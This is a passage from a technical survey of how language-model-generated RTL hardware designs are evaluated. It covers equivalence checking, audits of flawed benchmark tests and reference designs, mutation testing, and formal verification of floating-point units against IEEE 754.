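| RealBench modules | GPT-4o | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% |
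| RealBench modules | DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| RealBench modules | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3% |
| RealBench modules | o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| NotSoTiny | Qwen3-Coder | about 83% | 23.4% | about 72% |

The 83% for Qwen3-Coder is an estimate, which assumes that its compiled code passed the tests at the 95–97% rate.

The size of the gap depends mainly on the quality of the tests. NotSoTiny's tests check almost nothing, so passing them is hardly evidence of correctness. RealBench's tests are much better, and for most models shown, the large majority of designs that passed were equivalent to the reference. Jin and colleagues conclude that only formal verification gives reliable scores. o1-preview is a partial exception, since all eight of its modules that passed the tests were equivalent, but eight is a small sample.

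GPT-4-Turbo's 53% is also based on less data than it seems. The model generated 20 answers for each of the 60 modules, or 1,200 in total. About 113 passed the tests, and about 53 of those were equivalent to the reference. The other 60 or so could all be answers to the same three modules, because models run at a low temperature, as this one was, tend to give similar answers each time.

Each figure in the last column is best read as an upper limit on the share of test-passing designs that are wrong, because the equivalence check may have rejected some designs for harmless differences and failed to find a proof for others.

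### RTL-BenchLS and the round trip

Writing specifications by hand, as the RealBench team did, limits a benchmark to a few dozen tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchLS*, get around this by having the model write the specification. They call the procedure a *round trip*:

1. The model reads a module and describes it. The description may be no longer than the code, and a script rejects it if it contains Verilog.
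2. In a fresh session, the same model sees only the description and writes the module again.
3. A formal tool checks whether the new module is equivalent to the original.

The original module supplies both the question and the reference, so nobody has to write a specification or a testbench. The first version of the benchmark, from June 2026, had over 10,000 designs. A later revision has more than 17,000 tasks of 12 kinds, including 9,696 single-module round trips. It also has 705 ordinary tasks, in which the model writes the module from a checked specification.

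The table shows the best score among the eight models in the revised version.

| Task on a single module | With a supplied specification | With the model's own description |
|---|---|---|
| Write the module | 74.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 44.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Fill in a missing block | 67.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 29.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Repair a planted bug | 70.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 74.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

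In the June version, the best score for rebuilding a module from a plain-language description was about 23%. The revision changed both the tasks and the models, so the rise to 44.0% isn't a reliable measure of progress. Wang and colleagues also had access to a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, since they used GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge in some of their other evaluations.

The two columns use different sets of designs, which could explain part of the difference between them. But the round trip does make the task harder. On VerilogEval, where both kinds of task use the same designs, GPT-5.4 solved 82.1% of the problems from the supplied descriptions and 64.1% by round trip.

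A description can sound right but omit something essential. One module computes a 16-bit CRC, an error-detecting code, by shifting bits along a register and applying XOR at positions 0, 5 and 12. In its description, GPT-4o wrote only that "certain bits" use XOR. Many circuits fit that description, and the one GPT-4o wrote from it was not equivalent to the original. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 listed all three positions and rebuilt the circuit correctly.

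The form of the description also affects how many circuits a model can rebuild. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuilt 52.1% of the circuits when it described them as Python programs, compared with 39.5% when it used descriptions of about the same length organized around diagrams. A program has to give a definite result for every input it handles, so it is harder to be vague in Python than in English.

Whole projects are harder still. The revised benchmark scores these by the share of separate checks that pass, and the best round-trip score for writing a project was 27.5%. On one project, a display controller with 15 source files, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the files and passed three of five tests. DeepSeek V3.2 reached its 32-step limit with one faulty connection left to repair. Its version did not compile, so it failed all five tests.

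Contamination is a concern for this benchmark because over 9,000 of its designs come from four public RTL datasets, and a model that has seen a circuit may need only a hint to reproduce it. To test for this, the team rewrote the specifications of the ordinary module-writing tasks in a different style. In 2.8% of cases, GPT-5.4 passed with the original wording and failed with the new one. This shows that the model doesn't depend much on the exact wording of the specification. It is weaker evidence about whether the model memorized the code, because a model that recognizes the circuit could pass with either wording.

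### Correct designs that fail the check

Equivalence checking can accept a circuit that is written differently from the reference but behaves the same way. In one RTL-BenchLS task, the model has to repair a bug in the open-source processor Ibex that the developers had fixed by changing one number. Llama 3.3 instead rewrote the expression, and its repair was functionally equivalent to the official one, though a text comparison would have rejected it.

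However, a generated design can meet the task description and still fail the equivalence check. The reference design defines every output in every clock cycle, while the description usually leaves some of this behaviour unspecified. If the generated design handles an unspecified case differently from the reference, the check marks it wrong.

The serial ones counter from earlier shows how this happens. It receives three bits one at a time, and its answer counts only when the third bit arrives. Until then, the reference shows a running total. Another designer might hold the output at 0 until the answer is ready. For the input bits 1, 0, 1, the two designs give:

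| Clock cycle | Reference | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (answer valid) | 2 | 2 |

Both give the right answer whenever it counts, but a miter signals a difference in the first cycle, and the alternative fails.

Latency causes the same problem. Designers often put an extra register before an output so that the circuit can run at a higher clock speed, which delays the answer by one cycle. The delay is harmless if the rest of the chip waits for a "done" signal, but it breaks the chip if the other parts read the output at a fixed time. A miter that compares outputs cycle by cycle rejects the design in both cases.

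Two otherwise identical designs can also differ briefly at the start of a reset, because an asynchronous reset clears the registers as soon as the signal arrives, while a synchronous one waits for the next clock tick. This is harmless if nothing reads the outputs at that moment. Ghorab and colleagues note that their check assumes comparable reset states, and that it may accept different reset styles if the designs settle into the same behaviour.

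A chip may not use all of a module's outputs. Suppose a chip contains the 3-bit ones counter but uses only the upper bit of its output, which is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. The lower bit could then be anything for each of the eight input combinations, so $2^8 = 256$ different functions would work equally well in that chip, but an equivalence check on the module accepts only one of them.

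NotSoTiny is the most exposed to these problems because the surrounding code is the only specification the model gets. That code shows the names and widths of the missing module's connections, and it may show which outputs the chip uses and when. But if the missing module holds a table of constants, for example, the model may be unable to infer them from the other modules. A failure on such a task reflects missing information more than poor circuit design.

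The paper doesn't separate failures of this kind from real bugs. It reports how much of each design matched by dividing the design into pieces that Yosys checks separately. Qwen3-Coder matched on an average of 66.8% of pieces over all tasks. If code that didn't compile counts as zero, the designs that compiled but failed matched on about 68% of their pieces on average. So most were partly right, but the remaining pieces could contain serious bugs, harmless differences or both.

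The other two benchmarks reduce the problem by specifying more. RealBench's specifications include details such as whether the reset is asynchronous. For the whole-system tasks, Jin and colleagues focused on a testbench for the complete design and did not examine the details of individual modules, reasoning that these can vary without making the system wrong. The RTL-BenchLS team revised its supplied specifications until each identified one particular module, including its reset conditions. This makes GPT-5.6 Sol's 74.2% easier to interpret than the scores on NotSoTiny. The revisions don't help with the round trip, where a model can fail a task because its description left out a detail that no user of the circuit would care about.

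Another approach would be to put the generated module back into the chip and check the whole chip for equivalence. Differences on outputs the chip doesn't use would then not affect the result. However, the tool would have to analyze a much larger circuit, and Jin and colleagues found formal checks slow on large designs.

### Tasks the tool can handle

An equivalence-checking tool may fail to prove that two designs behave identically even when they do. NotSoTiny had 3,062 tasks after removing duplicates, and tested its checking script by comparing each original module with itself. The script should have accepted every module, since any design is equivalent to itself, but it accepted only 1,114. NotSoTiny dropped the other 1,948 tasks.

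Dropping these modules was sensible, since even a perfect answer would have failed. But the script could not confirm an obvious equivalence in 64% of cases, so the benchmark includes only modules that one tool could verify. A model's score on these 1,114 tasks may not carry over to Tiny Tapeout designs in general.

Comparing a module with itself is also the easiest test, because the two copies share every internal signal and so give the solver as many matching points as possible. A language model's correct answer may have differently structured logic, with few or no matching points. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee that the tool can recognize correct answers to the remaining tasks, and it gives an advantage to a model that reproduces the original code from memory.

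For circuits with memory, the team used the Yosys command `equiv_induct` with a limit of 30 cycles. Ghorab and colleagues warn that the check may miss bugs that appear only after more than 30 cycles. The warning would be correct for bounded model checking, but `equiv_induct` performs an induction step, which can start from any state.

In the earlier example, a hidden counter corrupts the output on the thousandth cycle. The solver can start the run 30 cycles before the corruption. The outputs then agree for 30 cycles and differ on the next, so the induction step fails and the tool doesn't accept the design.

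The limit is more likely to make the tool reject correct designs. Suppose the original module sends a pulse every 1,000 cycles by counting up, and the model's version does the same by counting down. After a reset, their outputs always match. But the solver can start the two counters out of step, in a combination that never occurs in practice, so that both outputs stay at 0 for 30 cycles and then one design sends its pulse before the other. The induction step fails, and a correct answer counts as wrong. A higher limit would let the tool prove more designs equivalent, but each proof would take longer.

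The command leaves out the start of the run, although the paper describes a base case in which both designs begin from reset. This omission lets few errors through in circuits with a reset input. The solver treats the reset as another input and can switch it on mid-run, so it will find a wrong reset value that affects the outputs.

RTL-BenchLS guarded against wrongful acceptance more directly. It planted bugs in each reference design and admitted the design to the benchmark only after confirming that the testbench or formal script detected them. A similar experiment could measure wrongful rejection. It would use a synthesis program to rebuild reference designs from different gates without changing their function, then record the share of rebuilt designs that the script fails to accept.

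## Audits of the benchmarks' own tests and references

A benchmark score is meaningful only if the task description, the test and the reference design agree. In 2026 several teams checked for such agreement and found tasks on which correct designs fail or wrong designs pass. Most of these tasks have one of three faults, which bias scores in different ways.

| Fault | Consequence | Effect on scores |
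|---|---|---|
| The test accepts too much | Some wrong designs pass | Too high |
| The description leaves a choice open, but the test accepts only one option | Some correct designs fail | Too low |
| The reference is wrong | Designs that follow the description fail, and designs that repeat the mistake pass | Too low for a model that works from the description; too high for one that has memorized the reference or gets feedback from the test |

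### Planted faults that the tests miss

The RTL-BenchLS team planted bugs in its reference designs to see whether its checks would detect them. In this technique, called *mutation testing*, engineers make a small change to a correct design, such as swapping an AND for an OR, and run the test on the changed copy, or *mutant*. The test's *kill rate* is the share of mutants it rejects.

In the gate version of the 3-bit ones counter, the upper output bit combines three AND terms. Deleting one term at a time gives three mutants. The earlier four-input test (000, 001, 011 and 111) rejects the mutant without `x[0] & x[1]`, which is wrong on 011. The other two mutants are wrong only on 101 and 110, which the test does not include, so the test's kill rate is one third.

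*GateTruth* applies this method to RTLLM v2.0, using automatic changes such as inverted outputs, flipped comparisons and deleted assignments. It covers the 46 of 50 designs whose references compiled and passed their own tests. Those tests caught 440 of 775 mutants, or 57%. The median kill rate per design was 74%, and 33 of the 46 tests fell below the audit's 95% standard. Thirteen tests caught every mutant and three caught none. One of those three was for an 8-bit adder, whose only mutant had an inverted sum.

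The tests for larger designs were weaker. The median kill rate was 100% for the third of designs with the fewest mutants and 61% for the third with the most. RTLLM scores are therefore probably too high, especially on the harder tasks. The equivalence checks on GPT-4-Turbo's RTLLM answers gave results consistent with this.

Some mutants survive because the change leaves the circuit's function intact, so no test can catch them and their survival doesn't mean the tests missed a fault. For example, replacing either OR in the ones counter's upper bit with an XOR doesn't change the output. The two gates differ only when both inputs are 1, which happens here only on 111, and on that input the remaining term sets the output to 1.

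The GateTruth project first excluded by hand the mutants it judged equivalent to the original code, and reported that all 60 tests in its suite met the 95% standard. It later ran the tests on 72 excluded mutants, and the tests caught 36, so at least half of those exclusions were mistakes. After this and a second correction, only 46 of the 60 tests met the standard. An equivalence check between each surviving mutant and the original would sort them more reliably.

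Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could review a module against its description without running it. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real errors made by language models but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A simulator finds errors differently from a reviewer, but the result is a reason not to treat a kill rate as the share of a model's mistakes that a test would catch.

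A solver can also show that a test is too weak, by showing that two designs that pass it compute different functions. *Ask the model k times* (Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) does this for ResBench, another benchmark of generated circuits. In four of the seven modules it reports on, designs that passed the official test computed different functions. One is an air-quality circuit whose test tries three of 16.7 million possible inputs. Given readings of 254, 255 and 251, one passing design picks 251 as the smallest and another picks 254.

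### One description, two correct circuits

RTLLM's `serial2parallel` task asks for a circuit that receives bits one at a time and outputs each group of eight together, with a `valid` signal to show when the output is ready. In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit could raise `valid` either in the cycle when the eighth bit arrives or one cycle later and still match the description.

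In Verilog, the two readings can differ by a single register. Suppose `count` holds the number of bits already stored:

```
assign valid = (count == 7);                   // first reading
always @(posedge clk) valid <= (count == 7);   // second reading
```

| Clock cycle | Bit arriving | `valid`, first reading | `valid`, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Seventh | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Eighth | 1 | 0 |
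| 9 | First of the next group | 0 | 1 |

The official test accepts only the second reading, so a design that follows the first fails even though it matches the description. Kong and colleagues' own system failed the task this way. The system must quote a sentence from the description for every behaviour it plans, but both readings satisfy that rule. A model can pass by guessing the right reading, by having seen the reference in training, or by revising its design after the test fails.

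The same test also accepts faulty code. In the *GateTruth* audit, it caught only 31% of the planted faults, or 44% excluding mutants that timed out.

In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how common flawed descriptions are. They ran several models on each benchmark and collected the tasks that every model failed. A language-model agent then compared the generated code with the description and the test to decide whether a flaw in the task had caused the failures, and engineers verified the flaws it identified. Two more agents rewrote and reviewed the descriptions so that they matched the tests.

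| Benchmark | Flawed tasks | GPT-4o, before and after repair | Claude 3.7, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v1, machine-written | 11 of 143 (7.7%) | 74.1% → 77.6% | 76.9% → 78.2% |
| VerilogEval v1, human-written | 14 of 156 (9.0%) | 67.3% → 71.1% | 80.1% → 79.8% |
| VerilogEval v2 | 8 of 156 (5.1%) | 68.8% → 71.4% | 76.3% → 76.9% |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 5 of 50 (10.0%) | 68% → 70% | 70% → 70% |
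| CVDP, category 2 | 4 of 94 (4.3%) | 19.1% → 20.2% | 21.3% → 22.4% |
| CVDP, category 3 | 5 of 77 (6.5%) | 35.1% → 33.8% | 39.0% → 39.0% |

Some descriptions did not specify whether a reset should wait for the clock, or that a register had to start at 0. One left out the required module name, and GPT-4o failed the task because it named its module `TopLevel` instead of `TopModule`. A CVDP description contained sample code with a syntax error, and models copied the error.

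Most scores rose slightly after the repairs. Each change of about one point on CVDP represents a single task, so it could be chance. These models are old and also failed many sound tasks. The flaws matter more for a current model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which fails 9.2% of attempts on the human-written VerilogEval problems. Flawed tasks could account for a large part of those failures.

This search starts from tasks that every model fails, so it can't find tests that are too easy to pass, or flawed tasks that a model passed by luck or from memory. It also relies on a language model to recognize that a failed design was correct. In Mahmud's experiments, on equal numbers of correct and buggy modules, the 12 reviewers wrongly rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. An agent with the same tendency would reject the correct design and miss the flawed task, so the true rates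 may be higher.

### Five designs from one contract

*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) audited 236 problems and found 26 with defects that affect whether a design passes.

| Defect | VerilogEval (156) | RTLLM (50) | ChipBench, self-contained modules (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contradictory*: the test expects something other than what the description specifies | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
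| *Unreliable*: the test is faulty, so its result says little about the design | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| *Ambiguous*: the description is incomplete or inconsistent, and the test accepts one reading | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 14 | 26 |

Almost half of the ChipBench problems are defective, which helps explain why its scores were so low at the start of 2026.

Li and colleagues also built a system that generates circuits by *stepwise refinement*, and this can expose ambiguity without using the benchmark's test. It works in three stages:

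1. A language model translates the description into a formal contract in Dafny. The contract can include conditions that must hold in every clock cycle.
2. The system replaces the contract with code piece by piece. At each step the model proposes a design decision, and the system applies it only if Dafny proves that the result still satisfies the contract.
3. When only code is left, a compiler translates it into Verilog.

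The example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers in registers `a` and `b`. The contract requires that this divisor never change but leaves the method open. The model first proposes that `a + b` must shrink in every cycle, to ensure progress. Dafny finds a counterexample in which the registers are equal, so no update can both shrink the sum and preserve the divisor. The system backtracks, and the model splits the problem into three cases, each of which Dafny can prove. The circuit subtracts `b` from `a` if `a` is larger, subtracts `a` from `b` if `b` is larger, and does nothing if they are equal.

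Every finished design comes with a proof that it satisfies the contract, so if two designs for the same contract behave differently, the contract must leave that behaviour open. With ordinary generated code, a difference could just as well mean that one design has a bug.

Li and colleagues had the model list the behaviours that the contract left open and produce five varied designs per problem. On every ambiguous problem, at least two of the five designs behaved differently. On the contradictory problems, none of the five passed the official test, because each followed a contract that the test contradicts. Unreliable problems were harder to detect because the fault is in the test and the method checks only the description.

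These results come from problems already known to be defective, so they don't measure how often five designs would also differ on a sound problem. There, the behaviour left open may be harmless, like the output of the serial ones counter before its answer is ready. The method will also miss an ambiguity if the model settles it in the first stage, while writing the contract, because all five designs will follow that choice.

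### Wrong references and tests

VerilogEval and ChipBench judge designs against the reference, so a wrong reference always passes its own test.

The reference for VerilogEval's Problem 93 is incorrect. The problem description contains a Karnaugh map, a grid that gives the required output for each combination of inputs. In one column of the map, the output is 1 if `c` is 1 or `d` is 0. The reference checks only whether `d` is 0, so it outputs 0 instead of 1 when `c` and `d` are both 1. All 12 models in Mahmud's study rejected this reference, and it was the only module on which all of them were marked wrong.

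Hsin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *EvolVE*, worked with chip engineers on a corrected version of the benchmark, Mod-VerilogEval v2. They clarified the description of Problem 93 and repaired many others:

- In Problem 62, they changed the reference, whose choice between two inputs didn't match the description.
- In Problem 63, they added the direction of a shift register to the description.
- In Problem 99, they corrected two mismatched port names. Kong and colleagues found that these names stopped the simulation before it tested anything.
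- In Problems 116, 124, 151 and 156, they rewrote references that produced undefined or disconnected outputs.
- In all references, they removed `initial` blocks, which set a register's value at the start of a simulation but don't describe synthesizable hardware. Where a circuit needs a known starting value, they added a reset signal and mentioned it in the description.

Such starting values also caused errors in RTLReviewBench. Most of its buggy modules are language-model answers that failed VerilogEval's tests. On inspection, Mahmud found that 6 of the original 120 buggy modules were functionally equivalent to their references. Three had the same logic as their references but contained a simulated delay that made their outputs arrive too late for the test's very fast clock. The other three differed from their references only at the start of the simulation, in one or two samples out of 100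 or more.

The reviewers had accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 cases. The benchmark had counted each acceptance as a missed bug, and these made up half of all the misses it recorded. Mahmud removed the six modules from the main results and notes that a formal equivalence check would be more thorough than inspection. The modules also show that VerilogEval's tests reject some correct designs, which makes the models that generated them look worse than they are.

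RTLLM writes the expected outputs directly into its tests, so a reference can fail its own test. According to *GateTruth*, the reference for `radix2_div`, a divider, fails because it returns 6400 in hexadecimal for 123 divided by 123, where the test expects 1. Kong and colleagues found that the same test also requires a signal called `res_ready`, with which the receiver confirms that it is ready for the result. The task description never mentions this signal, so a model that works only from the description has no reason to include it. Another RTLLM test, for `clkgenerator`, reads the clock at the same instant as the design changes it, so the result depends on which event the simulator processes first.

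The audits disagree on which tasks are defective. Hsin and colleagues name 16 VerilogEval problems that they repaired. Only two of these, Problems 62 and 93, are among the four that Li and colleagues list, partly because Li and colleagues counted only defects that affect the result. Kong and colleagues blame the model for failures on Problems 149 and 153, which Li and colleagues classify as contradictory and ambiguous. Kong and colleagues argue that the model consistently misreads these problems, because every new attempt failed in nearly the same way. But a test that contradicts the description would produce the same pattern.

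### Test feedback and the 26 defective problems

Li and colleagues measured how much systems gain on defective problems when they can use the official test. They compared a single answer with two agent systems, MAGE and ACE-RTL, and with their own system. The table gives the number of problems passed with Gemini 4 Argon.

| System | Uses the official test | Sound (210) | Contradictory (9) | Unreliable (9) | Ambiguous (8) |
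|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | No | 200 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| MAGE | No | 202 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Stepwise refinement | No | 201 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| MAGE | Yes | 210 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| ACE-RTL | Yes | 210 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Stepwise refinement, with amended descriptions | Yes | 204 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

With feedback from the test, MAGE's overall score rose from 90% to 99%. It passed 20 more problems, 12 of them defective, although only 11% of the set is defective. It could pass the contradictory ones only by departing from the description. Near-perfect scores from agents that revise their designs against the official tests therefore partly measure how well the designs fit those tests. ChipArc's 89% on ChipBench is one such score. It leaves out only one of the benchmark's 44 modules, so it probably includes some defective problems.

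Formal proof doesn't prevent a design from reproducing a benchmark's mistakes. When Li and colleagues amended the problem descriptions to include whatever the tests and references required, their own system passed six of the nine contradictory problems. Dafny had proved those six designs correct against contracts that now contained the mistakes.

Only one answer passed a contradictory problem without feedback, and it must also have departed from the description. A memorized solution would explain this, but one case is too few to tell.

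### A proposal to compare sampled answers with a solver

Khosh Solat and colleagues propose a check for engineers who have no reference and no finished test. The engineer asks a model for the same circuit several times, and a solver checks every pair of answers for equivalence. The engineer accepts the answers if they are all equivalent and treats any pair that isn't equivalent as a warning. The evidence is still preliminary, since this is a research proposal from August 2026 with a first experiment.

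Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, generated eight answers to each VerilogEval problem. These were compared with one another, then checked against the reference designs to find out which were correct. The table covers the 110 of 156 problems that could be scored.

| | All answers correct | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All answers equivalent | 44 | 3 |
| Some answers differ | 0 | 63 |

The comparison flagged 63 of the 66 problems that had a wrong answer. The best simple alternative, which flagged problems by the length of their description, caught only 7.6% of those 66 when set to raise no false alarms.

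The zero in the table is true by definition, because the experiment counts answers as correct only if they are equivalent to the reference, and therefore to each other. Outside a benchmark, two correct answers can differ, as the two versions of `serial2parallel` do. A disagreement therefore means that at least one answer is wrong or that the description leaves a choice open. An engineer would want to know about either, and the solver supplies an input on which the answers differ.

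Agreement is weaker evidence, because it proves only that the answers are equivalent to one another. They all come from the same model and description, so a single misreading can produce the same wrong circuit eight times. This happened in 3 of the 47 cases of agreement. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%.

One of the three was VerilogEval's Problem 89, which asks for a circuit that negates a number of any length as its bits arrive one by one. All eight answers tried to store 32 bits and negate them all at once.

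Sampling from several models might not solve this. One ResBench task asks for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Khosh Solat and colleagues looked at 23 wrong answers that compiled, from nine commercial models, and 22 of the answers computed the same wrong function. Those answers compared the input with an unsigned zero, which makes Verilog treat the input as unsigned too, so negative numbers pass through unchanged.

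## Floating-point designs checked against IEEE 754

Floating-point arithmetic has a reference standard, IEEE 754, that doesn't depend on how a model interprets a task. The standard, first published in 1985 and last revised in 2019, determines the result of each basic operation down to the last bit in nearly every case.

### What IEEE 754 fixes

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2, with a sign, an exponent and a *significand*, which holds the leading digits. IEEE 754's 16-bit format has 1 sign bit $s$, 5 exponent bits $e$ and 10 fraction bits $f$, and an ordinary number has the value $(-1)^s \times 1.f \times 2^{e-15}$. The leading 1 takes up no storage, so the format has 11 bits of precision. The 32-bit format has 24 and the 64-bit format has 53.

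The standard reserves the lowest and highest exponent codes for special values. The lowest code covers positive and negative zero and the *subnormal* numbers, which fill the gap between zero and the smallest ordinary number. The highest code covers the infinities and *NaN* ("not a number"), the result of operations such as infinity minus infinity.

The exact result of an operation usually falls between two numbers in the format. *When Double Rounding is Correct* (Saiki, Zorn and colleagues, 2026) defines a *correctly rounded* operation as the exact mathematical function followed by a single rounding. *Correct Approximation of IEEE 754 Floating-Point Arithmetic for Program Verification* (Bagnara, Bagnara and colleagues, 2019) notes that IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. The standard also requires it for fused multiply-add,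 which computes $a \cdot b + c$ and rounds only once.

There are five rounding rules. The default picks the nearest number and, in a tie, the neighbour whose last bit is 0. In the 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are $2^{-10}$ apart, which gives these results:

| Sum | Neighbour below | Neighbour above | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + 2^{-11}$ | $1$ (last bit 0) | $1 + 2^{-10}$ (last bit 1) | $1$ |
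| $(1 + 2^{-10}) + 2^{-11}$ | $1 + 2^{-10}$ (last bit 1) | $1 + 2^{-9}$ (last bit 0) | $1 + 2^{-9}$ |
| $1 + (2^{-11} + 2^{-21})$ | $1$ (last bit 0) | $1 + 2^{-10}$ (last bit 1) | $1 + 2^{-10}$ |

The first two sums are ties, and they round in opposite directions. The third is $2^{-21}$ above the halfway point, so it rounds up. A circuit therefore has to detect whether any of the bits it discards was a 1. Hardware designers store this in a *sticky bit*, the OR of all the lower bits. A circuit without one could treat the third sum as a tie and return 1.

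Correct rounding applies to one operation at a time, and a program built from correctly rounded operations can still behave incorrectly. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, a function used in neural networks that should never decrease as $x$ increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at the third representable number above 15. At that number, $1 + |x|$ falls exactly halfway between two representable values and rounds up, making the denominator slightly too large.

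### What it leaves open

A NaN has many possible bit patterns (2,046 in the 16-bit format), and the standard doesn't fully determine which one an operation returns. A correct design can therefore fail a bit-for-bit comparison unless the engineer tells the tool to treat all NaNs as equal. About 6% of all pairs of 16-bit inputs contain a NaN.

Bagnara and colleagues note that IEEE 754 also doesn't specify exactly when an operation must signal that a result was too small to represent accurately. The standard doesn't cover some formats that AI chips use, and it has no requirements for speed or area.

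The largest gap in IEEE 754 concerns functions such as sine, logarithm and the exponential. The standard recommends correct rounding for them but doesn't require it, according to *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025).

### FormalRTL: from a C model to checked RTL

An equivalence check requires an executable version of the standard. SoftFloat, a C library from Berkeley, provides this for the main IEEE 754 formats. It also settles the choices that the standard leaves open, including which NaN to return. Chip companies already use commercial tools to compare RTL with C models.

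Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, built a system in which language models write the RTL and such a tool checks it. The system takes a C model and a written specification, and works through them as follows:

1. **Split the C model.** A compiler finds the functions in the C code and works out which ones call which others. GPT-4.1 then writes a short specification for each function.
2. **Generate each module.** Starting with the functions that call no others, GPT-5 writes an RTL module for each C function, along with the harness that connects the two for checking. If the circuit needs several clock cycles, the harness also states how many, so that the tool compares the outputs when the answer is due.
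3. **Check C against RTL.** An academic tool called hw-cbmc looks for an input on which the C function and the module give different outputs.
4. **Repair.** If the tool finds one, a script cuts its report down to the faulty function and the signals that differ, and GPT-4.1 writes a patch. GPT-5 takes over after five failed attempts, and the system gives up after 20.
5. **Move up.** Once a module passes, the system can use it inside the modules that depend on it.

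The team ran this 20 times for each of 23 modules. Thirteen come from SoftFloat's 16-bit operations, and the other ten implement HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. IEEE 754 doesn't define HiFloat8, so the team wrote its own C models for it.

| Module | Passed on the first attempt | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| SoftFloat, average of 13 modules | 49.6% | 97.3% |
| Subtraction of significands | 5% | 95% |
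| Addition of significands | 35% | 85% |
| 16-bit multiplier, top level | 15% | 95% |
| HiFloat8, average of 10 modules | 49.0% | 94.5% |
| HiFloat8 adder, top level | 70% | 100% |
| The same adder with registers | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplier, top level | 95% | 100% |
| The same multiplier with registers | 60% | 80% |

These rates are for single modules, but a complete design needs all of its modules to pass. For the 16-bit adder, the two significand modules alone lower the combined rate to about 81%.

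Splitting the C model made a large difference. In a comparison run, the language model received the C code as plain text and had to write and repair the whole design at once, using the same checking tool. It did well on the smallest design but never produced a correct 16-bit adder, which takes about 1,130 lines of RTL.

The counterexamples also helped. On one HiFloat8 module, `normalize`, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 runs (95%) with counterexamples, but in only 11 of 20 (55%) when it learned only that the check had failed. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The experiment covered only this module, so the benefit could be larger or smaller on others.

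A design that passes is equivalent to the C model. For the 16-bit operations, this is strong evidence of correctness because the C model is SoftFloat, a widely used implementation of IEEE 754. The evidence is weaker for HiFloat8 because those designs are checked against the team's own C models.

The model also had an easier job here than on most benchmarks, because it could read the reference. Turning a C function into an equivalent circuit is closer to translation than to design. It did not produce very efficient circuits:

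| Multiplier | Area, FormalRTL | Area, engineers | Delay, FormalRTL | Delay, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 | 1,015 µm² | 743 µm² | 3.29 ns | 1.78 ns |
| 16-bit | 1,629 µm² | 1,343 µm² | 3.54 ns | 2.50 ns |

The generated HiFloat8 multiplier is 37% larger than the engineers' version and takes 85% longer to produce a result. The generated 16-bit multiplier is 21% larger and takes 42% longer.

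### RTLScout: all $2^{32}$ input pairs

*RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) started from a correct 16-bit multiplier and tried to make it smaller and faster. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 repeatedly rewrote the design, received measurements of its area and delay, and marked parts for automatic logic optimization. The system then tried different standard adder and multiplier structures and ran a long gate-level optimization.

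The smallest resulting design had 34% less area than the original, and the fastest had 38% less delay. Much of the improvement came from conventional optimization. The gate-level optimizer alone, with the same computing time it had in the full system, reduced the area by 23% and the delay by 35%.

A search like this can easily end on a design that is small because it is wrong on untested inputs. During the search, each candidate had to pass a simulation of about 18.9 million chosen input pairs, or 0.4% of the total. Arnold and colleagues then simulated every multiplier on their list of best designs on all $2^{32}$ pairs and compared the outputs with a bit-exact reference. For a circuit without memory, this check shows whether the design matches the reference on every input, as an equivalence proof would. Verification cost 41 cents of the $65 the project spent on models and computing.

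Testing every input pair is impractical at 32 bits. The team also improved a 32-bit floating-point adder, which has $2^{64}$ input pairs, and tested each candidate on 16 million of them, less than one in a trillion. The chosen pairs target difficult cases, so they are much better at finding errors than random pairs, but a rare error could still go undetected.

### ARCH HDL and the fused multiply-add

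A solver can check a 32-bit adder on every input, which simulation can't do. Zhao (2026), in *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL*, did this for ARCH, a hardware description language designed for language models to write. The paper doesn't say that a model wrote the floating-point units or their proofs, but a model writing hardware in ARCH can use a proved adder instead of writing its own.

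Zhao describes each operation once, and a program translates the description into SystemVerilog, into formulas for a solver, and into Lean. The solver proved 32-bit addition and subtraction equivalent to a standard formal definition of IEEE 754 arithmetic for all $2^{64}$ input pairs. This worked because the adder is only about 56 bits wide internally and contains no multiplier. Zhao also used Yosys to read the generated SystemVerilog and a solver to compare it with the formulas, and the two matched for all 24 operations.

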